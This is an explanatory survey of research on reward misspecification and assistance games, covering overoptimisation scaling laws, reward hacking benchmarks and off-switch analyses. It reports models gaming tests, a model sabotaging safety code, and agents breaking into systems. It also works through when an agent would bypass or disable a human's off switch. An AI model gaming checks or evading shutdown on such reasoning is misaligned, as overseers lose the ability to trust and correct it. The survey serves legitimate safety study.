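The nearly perfect model is far more accurate on randomly chosen drafts, with an average error of 0.015 compared with 0.8 for the noisy one. Choosing from more drafts helps up to about 50. With 1,000 drafts, there is a 63% chance that at least one contains an invented table, and that draft always scores highest. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a proxy is safe to optimise. It matters more whether the proxy's largest favourable errors exceed the real differences in quality.

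### Low error with high regret

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the training data cover every state and action, a small enough average error in the learned reward guarantees low regret for a policy that maximises it. The less often the data include the rarest states and actions, the smaller that error must be. For any fixed error above zero, there are plausible data distributions under which a reward model can stay within that error and still lead to a policy with high regret. This happens when some bad policy mostly does things that the data rarely include.

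For example, suppose a report has one accurate summary, with a reward of 1, and 200 inaccurate ones, each with a reward of 0. Whatever data the developers choose, at least one of the inaccurate summaries makes up no more than 0.5% of it. If a reward model gives that summary 1.1 and scores all the others correctly, its average error on the data is at most 0.0055. But a policy that maximises the estimated reward always writes that summary, so its true reward is 0.

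This is consistent with the classification theorem, which assumes a fixed distribution, because optimising the policy changes that distribution. Fluri and colleagues also show that keeping the policy close to its starting point, as developers usually do in RLHF, doesn't remove the problem in general.

### How the true reward rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to judge every output would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on pairs of responses labelled by the gold model. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold model's score.

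They plotted the results against the KL divergence, which measures how far the optimised policy π has moved from the original policy π₀:

KL(π‖π₀) = the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the outputs y that π produces.

For best-of-n sampling, this is approximately ln n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 100 drafts gives a KL of about 3.6. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these curves fitted the gain in gold score well:

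- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

α sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2, or about 150 drafts, with a gain of 1, and the gain falls back to zero by d = 4. The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, and larger proxies did better. Penalising KL divergence during reinforcement learning had roughly the same effect as stopping earlier.

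The curves were fitted to data from models that are now old, and were not derived from theory. The gold model also labelled every pair by the same standard the researchers later used for scoring, so the experiment leaves out the consistent human mistakes that Wen and colleagues measured. Those mistakes would make the problem worse.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, work out what a perfect optimiser would do. It maximises the average reward minus λ times the KL divergence, so a smaller λ lets the policy move further. The best policy is then

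π(y) proportional to π₀(y) e^(r(y)/λ),

and the gain in the reward it optimises is exactly λ[KL(π‖π₀) + KL(π₀‖π)].

If the proxy equals the true reward plus an error N(y), training on the proxy gives the policy that training on the true reward would give, but with each output's probability multiplied by e^(N(y)/λ) and the results rescaled to add up to 1. An error of 2 multiplies an output's probability before rescaling by about 7 when λ = 1, and by about 485 million when λ = 0.1.

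Suppose that before training, 60% of the assistant's summaries are accurate, 39% are plainly wrong, and 1% contain an invented table. The true reward is 1 for an accurate summary and 0 for the others. The proxy reward is the same, except that it is 2 for a summary with an invented table.

| λ | Accurate after training on the true reward | Accurate after training on the proxy | Invented tables after training on the proxy |
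|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 78% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 83% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 99% | 52% | 47% |
| 0.1 | Nearly 100% | 0.3% | 99.7% |

The proxy column rises and then falls, like the curves from 2022, and the gap between the two kinds of training grows as λ shrinks. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the gap is at most the proxy's root-mean-square error on the original policy's outputs, times the standard deviation of the true reward, times a constant that depends on λ. In this example the constant has to be at least 0.25 when λ = 1 and at least 10 when λ = 0.1, so the bound is less optimistic than it sounds next to the result of Fluri and colleagues.

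The same analysis supports the common remedy of averaging the scores of several reward models. With n models, the expected gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so 100 models leave about a fifth of the gap that four do. The proof assumes that the models are right on average and that their errors are independent. Reward models trained on the judgements of evaluators who all prefer fluent summaries will share that preference, and averaging will not remove it. The paper leaves such systematic errors to future work.

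### Refreshing the feedback during training

A proxy fails on outputs unlike those it learned from, so developers can collect judgements of the new outputs and use them to update the proxy, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested this idea on two tasks with no objective answer. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in alignment research. A stronger language model stood in for the human expert and provided detailed comments as well as a score out of 100.

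Training directly on about 100,000 expert scores raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. Ye and Benton treat this as the full possible improvement and ask how much of it methods that use fewer expert scores can recover. When a copy of the small model graded the work instead, the expert's score rose at first and then fell, usually within a few hundred training steps. Even the best version from before the fall recovered only 8% of the improvement for stories and 39% for plans.

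The better method trains the proxy grader to reproduce the expert's comments and scores, and repeats this training on new outputs at fixed intervals. For stories, it recovered all of the improvement with a third of the expert judgements, and about 80% with a twentieth. For research plans, it recovered all of the improvement with a tenth. Updating only the grader's instructions took even fewer resources, but it never recovered more than about 35% of the improvement on either task, and for research plans it was no better than leaving the instructions unchanged.

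The expert's written comments were important, because a grader that learned only from the numerical scores led to over-optimisation within 200 steps of every update, even with plenty of data. The researchers also found over-optimisation hard to reverse, which is a reason to check for it often.

A decent proxy helps at first because, after a small training step, the expert's average score changes roughly in proportion to how well the proxy's scores agree with the expert's on the policy's current outputs. Agreement on earlier outputs is less informative because the policy has since changed. In later rounds with the story writer, the expert's score sometimes fell even though the two sets of scores were still positively correlated on current outputs.

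The savings depend on an expert whose judgement is worth recovering. The expert was a language model, and each method had only one or two training runs. Even direct training on the expert's scores eventually made the outputs collapse into repetitive patterns, so the researchers stopped the training manually. The expert's score was itself a proxy, and if an expert has a blind spot, its new judgements would have the same one.

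### An argument that optimisation leads to catastrophe

Most of these failures are harmless, and developers can usually fix a proxy once they notice the problem. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that this will stop being true for sufficiently capable agents. In one of their examples, an agent maintains the software that runs an electricity grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages happen because safety systems shut equipment down, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The developers could rule out this plan, but there may be too many other bad plans to list in advance.

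The formal argument has six premises:

1. The designer has a true reward for every possible outcome. It depends only on the outcome, and not on how the agent brought it about. The agent doesn't know it.
2. The designer gives the agent a proxy reward before it starts, and never changes it.
3. The proxy carries a limited number of bits of information about the true reward. If the designer sends a message of k bits and the agent builds the proxy from that message, the proxy carries at most k bits.
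4. The agent knows exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.
5. Rewards are independent across outcomes, so learning that one outcome is good says nothing about any other.
6. Which outcomes the agent can reach also says nothing about which are good.

Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe as an expected true reward below a threshold V†, which lies between two reference points. The higher one, the contemporary value V₀, is the best average true reward that a policy can achieve if it contains no information about the environment or the true reward. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but does no great harm. The lower one, the primordial value V̄, is the best average true reward that a fully capable agent can produce by maximising a proxy that contains no information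 about the environment or the true reward. Such an agent might rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary formula, so V̄ could be far lower than V₀.

The main theorem gives the minimum number of bits that the proxy must carry to avoid catastrophe:

bits ≥ D(V†, V̄ + σ̄/2) / p.

Here σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximises the uninformed proxy. D(x, y) = x log₂(x/y) + (1 − x) log₂((1 − x)/(1 − y)) measures how far apart the probabilities x and y are. The number p describes how reachable outcomes are. Each outcome has a highest probability with which the agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might be in, and p is the largest of these averages.

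Suppose one outcome in 10,000 has a reward of 1 and the rest have a reward of 0. Then V̄ is 0.0001 and σ̄ is about 0.01. With a threshold of 0.5, D is about 2.8 bits. If no outcome is reachable more than one time in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.8 million bits. A comparison in which the evaluator picks one of two outcomes supplies at most one bit, so the designer needs at least 2.8 million comparisons.

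To see why we divide by p, suppose the outcomes fall into a million groups and the agent will be able to reach only one. The designer doesn't know which one, so within nearly every group, or at least enough of them, the outcome that the proxy scores highest must be good. Each group requires its own information, because nothing learned about one applies to another.

A further theorem concerns less capable agents, which start from the best uninformed policies and can move only a limited distance from them to increase the proxy. However few bits the designer can supply, there is some proxy and some amount of optimisation for which the agent does better than V₀, as long as some of the starting policies have higher true reward than others. The proof uses a proxy that is mostly noise with a trace of the true reward, and shows that optimising this proxy a little raises the true reward on average.

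Marklund and colleagues conclude that with a fixed proxy of this kind, avoiding catastrophe requires limiting the agent's capabilities, and that the right limit also produces valuable results. The evidence for the second conclusion is limited, because the theorem establishes an improvement over V₀ but not its size. The theorem also covers only one well-chosen proxy, so it gives no guarantee for the proxy a developer happens to have.

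### Testing the assumptions

The most doubtful premise is that rewards are independent. A reward model that has learned to penalise invented figures in medical reports will probably penalise them in financial reports too. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version in which outcomes fall into known categories. Outcomes in the same category have the same reward, and rewards are independent across categories. The formula stays the same, except that p now describes how reachable the categories are.

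Grouping outcomes into categories can reduce the bound from 2.8 million bits to about 3. This happens if "accurate summaries" is a single category and the assistant can write some accurate summary of almost any report, because p is then close to 1. The paper replies that outcomes in a category may all be reachable or unreachable together, in which case grouping them doesn't raise p. That is plausible for small groups of nearly identical outcomes but not for broad ones. The dispute is therefore about whether an agent can recognise a broad class of safe outcomes and reliably reach one of them. The agent also has to know the categories beforehand, and teaching it them could take a lot of information that the formula leaves out.

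The paper's estimate of the information needed seems too high for a related reason. It suggests that describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But D depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long their descriptions are. D would reach terabytes only if about one outcome in 2 to the power of several trillion were safe. Safe outcomes may well be that rare among all possible log files, because nearly all of those files are gibberish. But one short instruction can rule out gibberish, and premise 5 excludes instructions of that kind.

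The other premises describe a particular sort of agent. The paper acknowledges that designers could keep updating the proxy while the agent acts, that the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and that developers usually stop training early and then deploy a model with fixed parameters. Such a model doesn't explicitly maximise any proxy, and Turner's argument gives a reason to doubt that it does so implicitly. The abstract nevertheless claims that the results apply to "any objective produced by modern industrial AI development pipelines". The paper's definition of a proxy is broad enough to cover all these objectives, but nobody has shown that the rewards and agents in those pipelines satisfy the theorem's other conditions.

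### Automatic checks

Developers can avoid estimating a reward by having a program check the work. Many recent reasoning models are trained this way, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A sound proof checker, for example, accepts only valid proofs. If the true reward is for validly proving a precisely stated theorem, the checker's signal equals the true reward, and more optimisation can't make them diverge. The formal statement still has to express the theorem people had in mind.

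Software tests are a much weaker check because they cover only some inputs. A program that fails on 1% of inputs has an 82% chance of passing 20 random tests. A policy that can read the tests can pass all of them by writing a program that recognises those 20 inputs and returns the expected answers. If it can edit the test files, it can change them so that any program passes. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) add in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a check on the final answer ignores how the model reached it. A correct guess with invented reasoning earns the same reward as a careful derivation, so training can reinforce inventing reasoning.

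Reward hacking of this kind is now common enough to measure. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2026), in *ImpossibleBench*, changed the tests in programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. No solution that followed the instructions could pass, so every pass was a case of reward hacking. On one set of tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the time.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 reward hacked in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research engineering tasks, but in only 0.7% of attempts at a broader set of software tasks. The model could see the scoring code in the research engineering tasks. Because the rate depends heavily on the task, neither figure can be read as a general rate for the model. When METR asked o3 whether such behaviour matched what users wanted, it consistently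 said no. In August 2026, METR reported that OpenAI agents which had broken into another company's systems during an evaluation seemed mainly interested in how the evaluation was scored.

Reward hacking may lead to other kinds of misbehaviour. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks that they knew it could cheat on. As it learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in unrelated tests. When the researchers asked it to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary RLHF made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted on its own.

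The spread largely stopped when the researchers told the model in its training instructions that cheating was acceptable, even though the model still cheated. This suggests that the harm came partly from what the model learned cheating meant, not only from the cheating itself. The researchers had chosen tasks with known weaknesses and told the model about those weaknesses, so the experiment shows that the spread can happen but not how often. Wang and colleagues interpret results like these as a model learning a general strategy of satisfying the evaluator instead of doing the task. That would explain the spread, but other explanations also fit.

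### Many partial requirements

Developers who can't write one faithful reward may still be able to write many partial ones. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua base their framework, Aligned-PAC learning, on this idea. Each requirement in the framework consists of a loss, a distribution of examples, and the largest acceptable average loss. For the assistant, one requirement could be that at most 1% of doses in medical report summaries are wrong, and another that contract summaries rarely omit a deadline.

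The thresholds prevent gains on one requirement from making up for failures on another. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua illustrate this with a self-driving car that learns by imitating human drivers. The car's average loss can improve when it predicts slightly more accurately where people drive on a wide, empty road, even if it gets worse at avoiding rare hazards. With separate requirements, improvement on empty roads stops counting once the car is good enough there.

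In the framework, a large hypothetical population of requirements together represents what the designers want. The developers train on a random sample of these requirements and test the finished model on others it has never encountered. A model that has learned to exploit the training requirements should do worse on the new ones.

The test measures how far the model's average loss u exceeds each threshold τ and squares the excess. If the model meets the requirement, this number is 0. The misalignment gap is the average of these numbers over the whole population minus the average over the training requirements. To estimate the gap to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to use

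N = 8 ln(4/δ)/ε² fresh requirements and k = 1/ε examples for each,

both rounded up. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, ln(4/δ) is about 4.382, so N is 3,505.6, rounded up to 3,506, and k is 10. The developers also draw 3,506 times from the training requirements, with 10 new examples each time, which brings the total to 70,120 examples.

These numbers come from two kinds of error. Sampling only some of the requirements adds an error of up to 0.025 to each average. Judging each requirement from only 10 examples adds at most another 0.025, because chance failures can make a model that stays within a threshold appear to exceed it. The total error is therefore at most 0.05 for each average and 0.1 for the difference between them.

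An accuracy of 0.1 still allows large violations because the excesses are squared. With a population average of 0.1, the model could fail a tenth of the requirements as badly as possible, or exceed every threshold by about 0.32. Reducing ε to 0.01 raises the total to about 70 million examples. A more complex procedure reduces the growth from 1/ε³ to 1/ε², and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that no procedure can do better in the worst case, apart from constant factors.

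Developers who only want to catch substantial failures can use a test that needs fewer examples. They draw 60 requirements, check 35 examples of each, and accept the model only if it passes all 60. A model that exceeds more than 10% of the thresholds by more than 0.1 has at most a 5% chance of being accepted. The test takes 2,100 examples, but it may reject a good model that only just meets some of its thresholds.

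Both guarantees assume that all losses lie between 0 and 1, that the developers draw the requirements independently from the population, and that they finish the model before testing it. If they use the test results to choose between models or to continue training, they need new requirements or a different analysis. The guarantees apply only to testing. For training, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give a method that produces a model meeting all the training requirements. It works if some model can meet every requirement by a margin and if ordinary training reliably finds a nearly best model for any weighting of the requirements. It is an open question how many training requirements are needed for a model to meet unseen ones too.

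The hardest assumption is that the population of requirements represents what people want. One suggestion is to have an AI system generate the requirements, but that system might share blind spots with the model under test. Held-out requirements can't reveal a mistake that all the requirements share. Suppose all the losses come from the evaluator who approves every fluent summary. An assistant that writes fluent but inaccurate summaries can then pass all 3,506 fresh requirements, and its measured misalignment gap will be close to zero.

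## Agents that know the reward is hidden from them: assistance games

Most of the methods so far estimate the reward, and the agent then optimises that estimate as if it were correct. In an assistance game, the agent's objective is the true reward. The agent can't see this reward but knows that a person can, so it treats whatever the person does as evidence about the reward.

### The rules of the game

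Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a game for two players, a human and a robot:

1. Chance draws a starting state and a reward parameter θ from a prior distribution that both players know. Only the human sees θ.
2. At each step, both players see the current state and choose an action.
3. Both players score the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), and see each other's actions. The robot can base its choices only on the states and actions so far, so the reward remains hidden from it.
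4. The world moves to a new state, which depends on both actions, and the cycle repeats.

For the summarising assistant, θ could describe what the client needs the summary for. Chance fixes θ before the game begins, so unlike an agent with a riggable learning process, the assistant can't gain by asking her a leading question.

The robot also doesn't adopt the human's reward as its own. If it watches a woman make coffee every morning, it should learn to make coffee for her rather than to want coffee itself.

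Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the expert acts as if nobody were learning from her, but in an assistance game she has a reason to teach. In one of the paper's examples, a person makes two office supplies, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she makes two staples, they are worth 1.02, and the robot makes 90 more, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, they are worth only 1, but the robot concludes that she values the two kinds about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses 0.02 on her own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

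In the best solution, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, whereas an expert acting alone would do so only at exactly 0.5. People who know a system is learning from them may therefore violate the assumption it uses to interpret their behaviour.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a person steering a robot around a grid, with 500 randomly chosen rewards. An expert demonstration typically went straight to the best area and stayed there, while a teaching demonstration also visited other good areas. The robot had significantly lower regret after the teaching demonstrations, even though it interpreted both with ordinary maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

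Finding the best pair of policies is hard because a planner has to consider every rule for how the human would act given each possible θ, even though the robot only needs to remember the current state and its belief about θ. With five actions and ten possible values of θ, there are 5¹⁰ such rules, or nearly ten million, at every step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this exponential factor by using the fact that the human already knows everything relevant. The method also works for humans who are not fully rational.

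The best pair of policies also assumes that the two players agreed beforehand on how to play. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program the human to follow her policy from that pair.

### Assistance compared with fitting a reward first

In 2020, Rohin Shah and others compared assistance with reward learning, in which one process fits a reward to human feedback and another optimises it. An assistance agent uses a single policy to learn the reward and optimise it, so it can consider how its actions affect what it will learn.

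Suppose a client needs a summary for either her lawyers or her investors, with equal probability. The right emphasis earns the assistant a reward of 1 and the wrong one earns 0.4. The client is in meetings until the afternoon. If the assistant will never learn more about the reward, it should maximise the average of the rewards it considers possible, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove. Either version then earns 0.7 on average. But an assistance agent can spend the morning on chapters that both versions need and ask her in the afternoon which version she needs. If interrupting her reduces the reward by 0.05, the agent earns 0.95.

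Like the agents that take a penalty to see their reward, an agent in an assistance game has no reason to ask questions whose answers wouldn't change what it does. Reward learning methods can gain part of this advantage. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduces a method that chooses queries by how much they help find a good policy, instead of estimating the whole reward equally well. The method did significantly better than earlier ones in simulated driving and robotics tasks.

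Waiting for an answer is useful only if the agent can still act on it. Suppose the assistant could delete its notes on the legal chapters at midday and gain 0.02 by saving storage. If the client then needed the legal version, the assistant would lose 0.6, so it should keep the notes until she answers. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) contrasts keeping options open in this way with a general penalty for large effects on the world, which discourages whole plans. An agent that values its future options can start an ambitious plan and pause before the step that would remove those options.

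An assistance agent can also learn from actions that nobody intended as feedback. If the client opens the legal annex herself, the assistant can start to favour the legal version before she answers any question. Shah's *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World* extends this to things people did before the agent arrived. For example, a folder of old two-page summaries is evidence that someone wanted summaries of that length. An agent that only maximised the reward inferred from the folder would tend to leave everything as it was, because that reward favours the existing state. In an assistance game, the agent instead uses the folder to inform its starting belief about the reward, which later evidence can change.

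Fitting a reward first and then acting on it is a special case of assistance, in which the person acts only in a learning phase and the agent only in a deployment phase. An exact solution to the full game therefore can't do worse than this two-phase approach if the model is right. But planning in the full game is much harder, and the result depends more on the model of how the person behaves.

### The off-switch game

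An agent with almost any fixed goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve the goal afterwards. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, ask whether uncertainty about the reward can change this. The agent has a plan and three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the off switch. The client receives the plan's value, U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
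- It can defer, which means announcing the plan and waiting. The client then either allows the plan, which is worth U, or switches the agent off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the assistant plans to send a summary to the client's board. The plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6, and −20 with probability 0.4 if the summary reveals something the client wants kept private. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. If the client knows which case applies and always chooses correctly, deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because she stops the plan when it would do harm. Deferring is therefore better than acting or switching off.

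Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a fully rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks its plan could be either good or bad, even if it is highly confident in the plan.

The client's decision must depend on whether the plan is good. If a faulty switch turned the agent off half the time at random, deferring would be worth −1, half the value of acting, and the agent would do better to switch itself off.

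Now suppose the client makes the wrong choice with probability q. She allows a good plan with probability 1 − q and a bad one with probability q, so deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − q) − 0.4 × 20 × q = 6 − 14q.

This is better than switching off only while q is below 3/7. The condition becomes much stricter as the agent grows more confident that the plan is good:

| Probability that the plan is good | Act at once | Defer to a perfect judge | Defer to someone who errs with probability q | Deferring is best while q is below |
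|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 6 − 14q | 0.43 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 − 10.5q | 0.095 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.9 − 10.1q | 0.020 |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 | 9.99 − 10.01q | 0.002 |

At 0.95, deferring can gain at most 1 over acting, and a client who errs even one time in ten makes deferring a loss. An agent that is certain its plan is good will bypass anyone who might make a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves, under several models of human error, that an agent will defer to a person of limited rationality only if it is uncertain. It concludes that developers shouldn't build such agents from machine-learning models that ignore uncertainty.

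People are usually more careful when more is at stake, so a constant error rate is a harsh assumption. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that the client allows a plan worth U to her with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/b)), where a larger b means more mistakes. With b = 10, she allows the good plan 73% of the time and the bad one 12% of the time. When the agent is 60% confident that the plan is good, deferring is worth about 3.4, so it defers. At 95%, deferring is worth about 6.8 and acting is worth 8.5, so it acts. With b = 2, she hardly ever makes a mistake over stakes this large, and the agent defers in both cases.

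For a belief that follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from deferring is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that she allows a plan of value U, and π′ is its slope. P(C) is the probability that she overrules the agent's best guess. The first term is what the agent gains because her choices depend on the plan's value, and the second is what it would lose if she overruled it at random. The agent defers when the first term is larger.

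An agent can be right not to defer to a human. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child a large red off switch. But a car that was wrong about how to drive safely would reason the same way.

Designers can't solve this by making the agent as uncertain as possible. In simulations with many different customers, the agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty gave it a stronger reason to defer but made it less useful, and its usefulness fell more when it had more plans to choose from.

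### When the agent's model is wrong

All these calculations use the agent's own beliefs. Suppose the plan is good only 60% of the time, but the agent believes the figure is 99% because its prior is faulty. The client errs 5% of the time. The agent should defer, because deferring is worth 5.3 on average and acting is worth −2, but it will calculate that acting is better.

An agent can also misinterpret a press of the switch. If it thought beforehand that the plan had a 95% chance of being good and knows that the client errs 5% of the time, a press lowers that chance to 50%. The plan's expected value is then −5, so the agent accepts her decision. If it started at 99.9%, the chance falls only to about 98%, and it dismisses the press as a mistake. If its prior assigns zero probability to the client's real objection, it will never consider that objection, however many times she presses the switch.

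In 2017, Ryan Carey gave examples in which programmers' errors in the possible reward functions removed an agent's reason to obey a shutdown command. He argued for safeguards that require less to be correct, such as one small component that developers have checked, rather than the whole prior and reward model.

In the same year, Smitha Milli and others took a more favourable view of disobedience. They showed that if people sometimes give orders that don't serve their own preferences, an agent that infers those preferences can do better than one that follows every order literally. But the agent performs worse if its model leaves out something people care about or misjudges how rational they are. They suggested that agents should look for signs that their model is wrong and err on the side of obedience.

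Milli's result is a good reason not to want complete obedience in ordinary work. Carey's objection seems stronger for an off switch, since people need the switch most when other parts of the system have failed. If the switch works only when the agent's model of the client is right, it can't protect her from errors in that model.

The prior may also be wrong because the client doesn't yet know what she wants. Standard assistance games assume she fully knows θ from the start. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot helping someone who is still learning her preferences, and notes that methods can fail if they treat her early choices as roughly optimal.

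Another response is to avoid inferring the goal. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues propose helping a person by increasing her empowerment, roughly her ability to influence what happens to her. In their example, a robot wrongly infers that someone wants to go through door B and opens only that one. A robot that tries to increase her empowerment opens B and C. It leaves A shut because she can't fit through it, and D because it leads to the same place as C. The method needs no list of possible goals, but it gives little guidance when a client needs one finished summary rather than more options.

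### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, raised a different objection, known as the problem of fully updated deference:

1. The agent defers because the person knows something about the reward that it doesn't.
2. It can learn this by watching her, asking questions and studying other evidence.
3. Once it has learned all it can, her decisions tell it nothing new.
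4. It then has no reason to defer, and will carry out its plan even if she objects.

The agent may stop deferring long before it has learned everything, if it finds a more reliable source of information than the client. In the off-switch game, her decision is its only source. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if there are others, the agent may have a reason to disable the switch, learn what it needs to, and then decide whether to act. For the agent that is 95% confident, with a client who errs 5% of the time, deferring is worth 8.975. If it can instead bypass her and read her old emails, which would let it judge the plan correctly 99% of the time, doing so is worth 9.395.

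If the agent has really learned what the client wants, overruling her mistakes is good for her, and she no longer needs the switch. This is true in the email example, where she gains 0.42 on average. But it depends on the prior being right and on the agent interpreting the evidence correctly. An agent can be certain of the wrong answer after seeing all the evidence. If its designers told it that approval always means accuracy, and its evaluators approve any fluent summary, then more approvals only make it more confident that they want fluency. The designers would want to correct the rule that connects approval to accuracy, but the agent is uncertain only about θ, not about that rule.

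The designers could also make the agent uncertain about the rule. This would help with the errors they thought of, but the agent would need another rule for learning which rules to trust, and the same argument would apply to that rule.

Another reply is that the agent may never finish learning. The client may have new needs each week, or know facts about the world that the agent doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that even an agent that knew her preferences exactly could do something disastrous if it lacked a crucial fact that she knew. The agent therefore has a lasting reason to consult her, but only on matters where she is still better informed and reliable enough. There may be fewer such matters as the agent becomes more capable.

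Fully updated deference is therefore mainly a problem when the agent's model is wrong. The argument shows that uncertainty about the reward won't by itself make an agent accept correction indefinitely, but not that such an agent would be harmful if its model were right.

### When the agent and the person see different things

The original off-switch game assumes that the person knows the value of the AI's plan. In 2024, Andrew Garber and others analysed a partially observable version, in which each player may know things that the other doesn't. They found that even when the person is perfectly rational, the best joint policy can have the AI act without giving her the chance to switch it off.

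Suppose the client knows whether a summary is for internal or external readers, and the assistant knows whether it has checked the figures. Neither knows what the other knows, and all four combinations are equally likely:

| | Figures checked | Figures not checked |
|---|---|---|
| Internal readers | +10 | +10 |
| External readers | +1 | −20 |

If the assistant always defers, the client allows internal summaries but stops external ones, because the external ones have an average value of −9.5. The overall average is then 5. It rises to 5.25 if the assistant sends checked summaries without asking and defers only when it hasn't checked the figures, because the client still stops the harmful summaries but no longer stops the external ones worth +1.

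The assistant bypasses her for her own benefit. If it could attach a note truthfully telling her whether it has checked the figures, it could always defer and still get a payoff of 5.25. Garber and others found that more communication never lowers the best achievable payoff, but adding a limited channel can make the agent defer less often. Someone worried about the agent's model may not think a higher payoff is worth the loss of control, because she can't tell from outside whether the agent had good reason to bypass her.

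### Building houses in Minecraft

Early experiments with assistance games used tiny worlds with about ten or fewer possible rewards. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a much larger world based on Minecraft. A person and an assistant build a house together in an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, using ten types of block, including air. Only the person sees the blueprint, which is one of about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible blueprints. Both players gain 1 point when either of them places or removes a block correctly, and lose 1 point when either makes a mistake.

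A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, failed at this. Most blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Even with a modified reward and extra training signals, it built only 7% of the house. The modified reward counted only the assistant's own blocks. The researchers warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

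Their own method separates guessing the goal from choosing actions. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search procedure, adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero, uses those predictions to compare possible actions. In the same test, this assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the number of actions the simulated person took from 200 to 158.

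The researchers also had to choose a model of the person. They recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions, then compared several models with what people did:

| Model of the person | House completed after 3 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with PPO to earn the most reward | 79% | 100% |
| Trained to imitate the recordings | 9% | 71% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 26% | 91% |
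| Real people | 25% | 95% |

The reward-maximising model also predicted individual actions very poorly, so assuming that people are nearly optimal, as much of inverse reinforcement learning does, would have been a bad choice here. The combined model predicted actions well and worked at a human pace, so the researchers used it to train the final assistant.

They compared this assistant with one that learned by imitation, first from 10,000 simulated building sessions and then from a human expert helper. Learning by imitation in this way resembles the supervised stage of training a language model.

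| Assistant | Actions by the simulated person | Share of the house built by the assistant | Helpfulness rating from real people, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Imitation | 241 | 3% | 1.7 |
| Assistance game | 179 | 26% | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | 4.0 |

In the study with real people, each participant built the same house five times: once for practice, then alone and with each of the three helpers in random order. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with the assistance-game assistant than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When it had misplaced several blocks and someone broke one or two, it removed the others.

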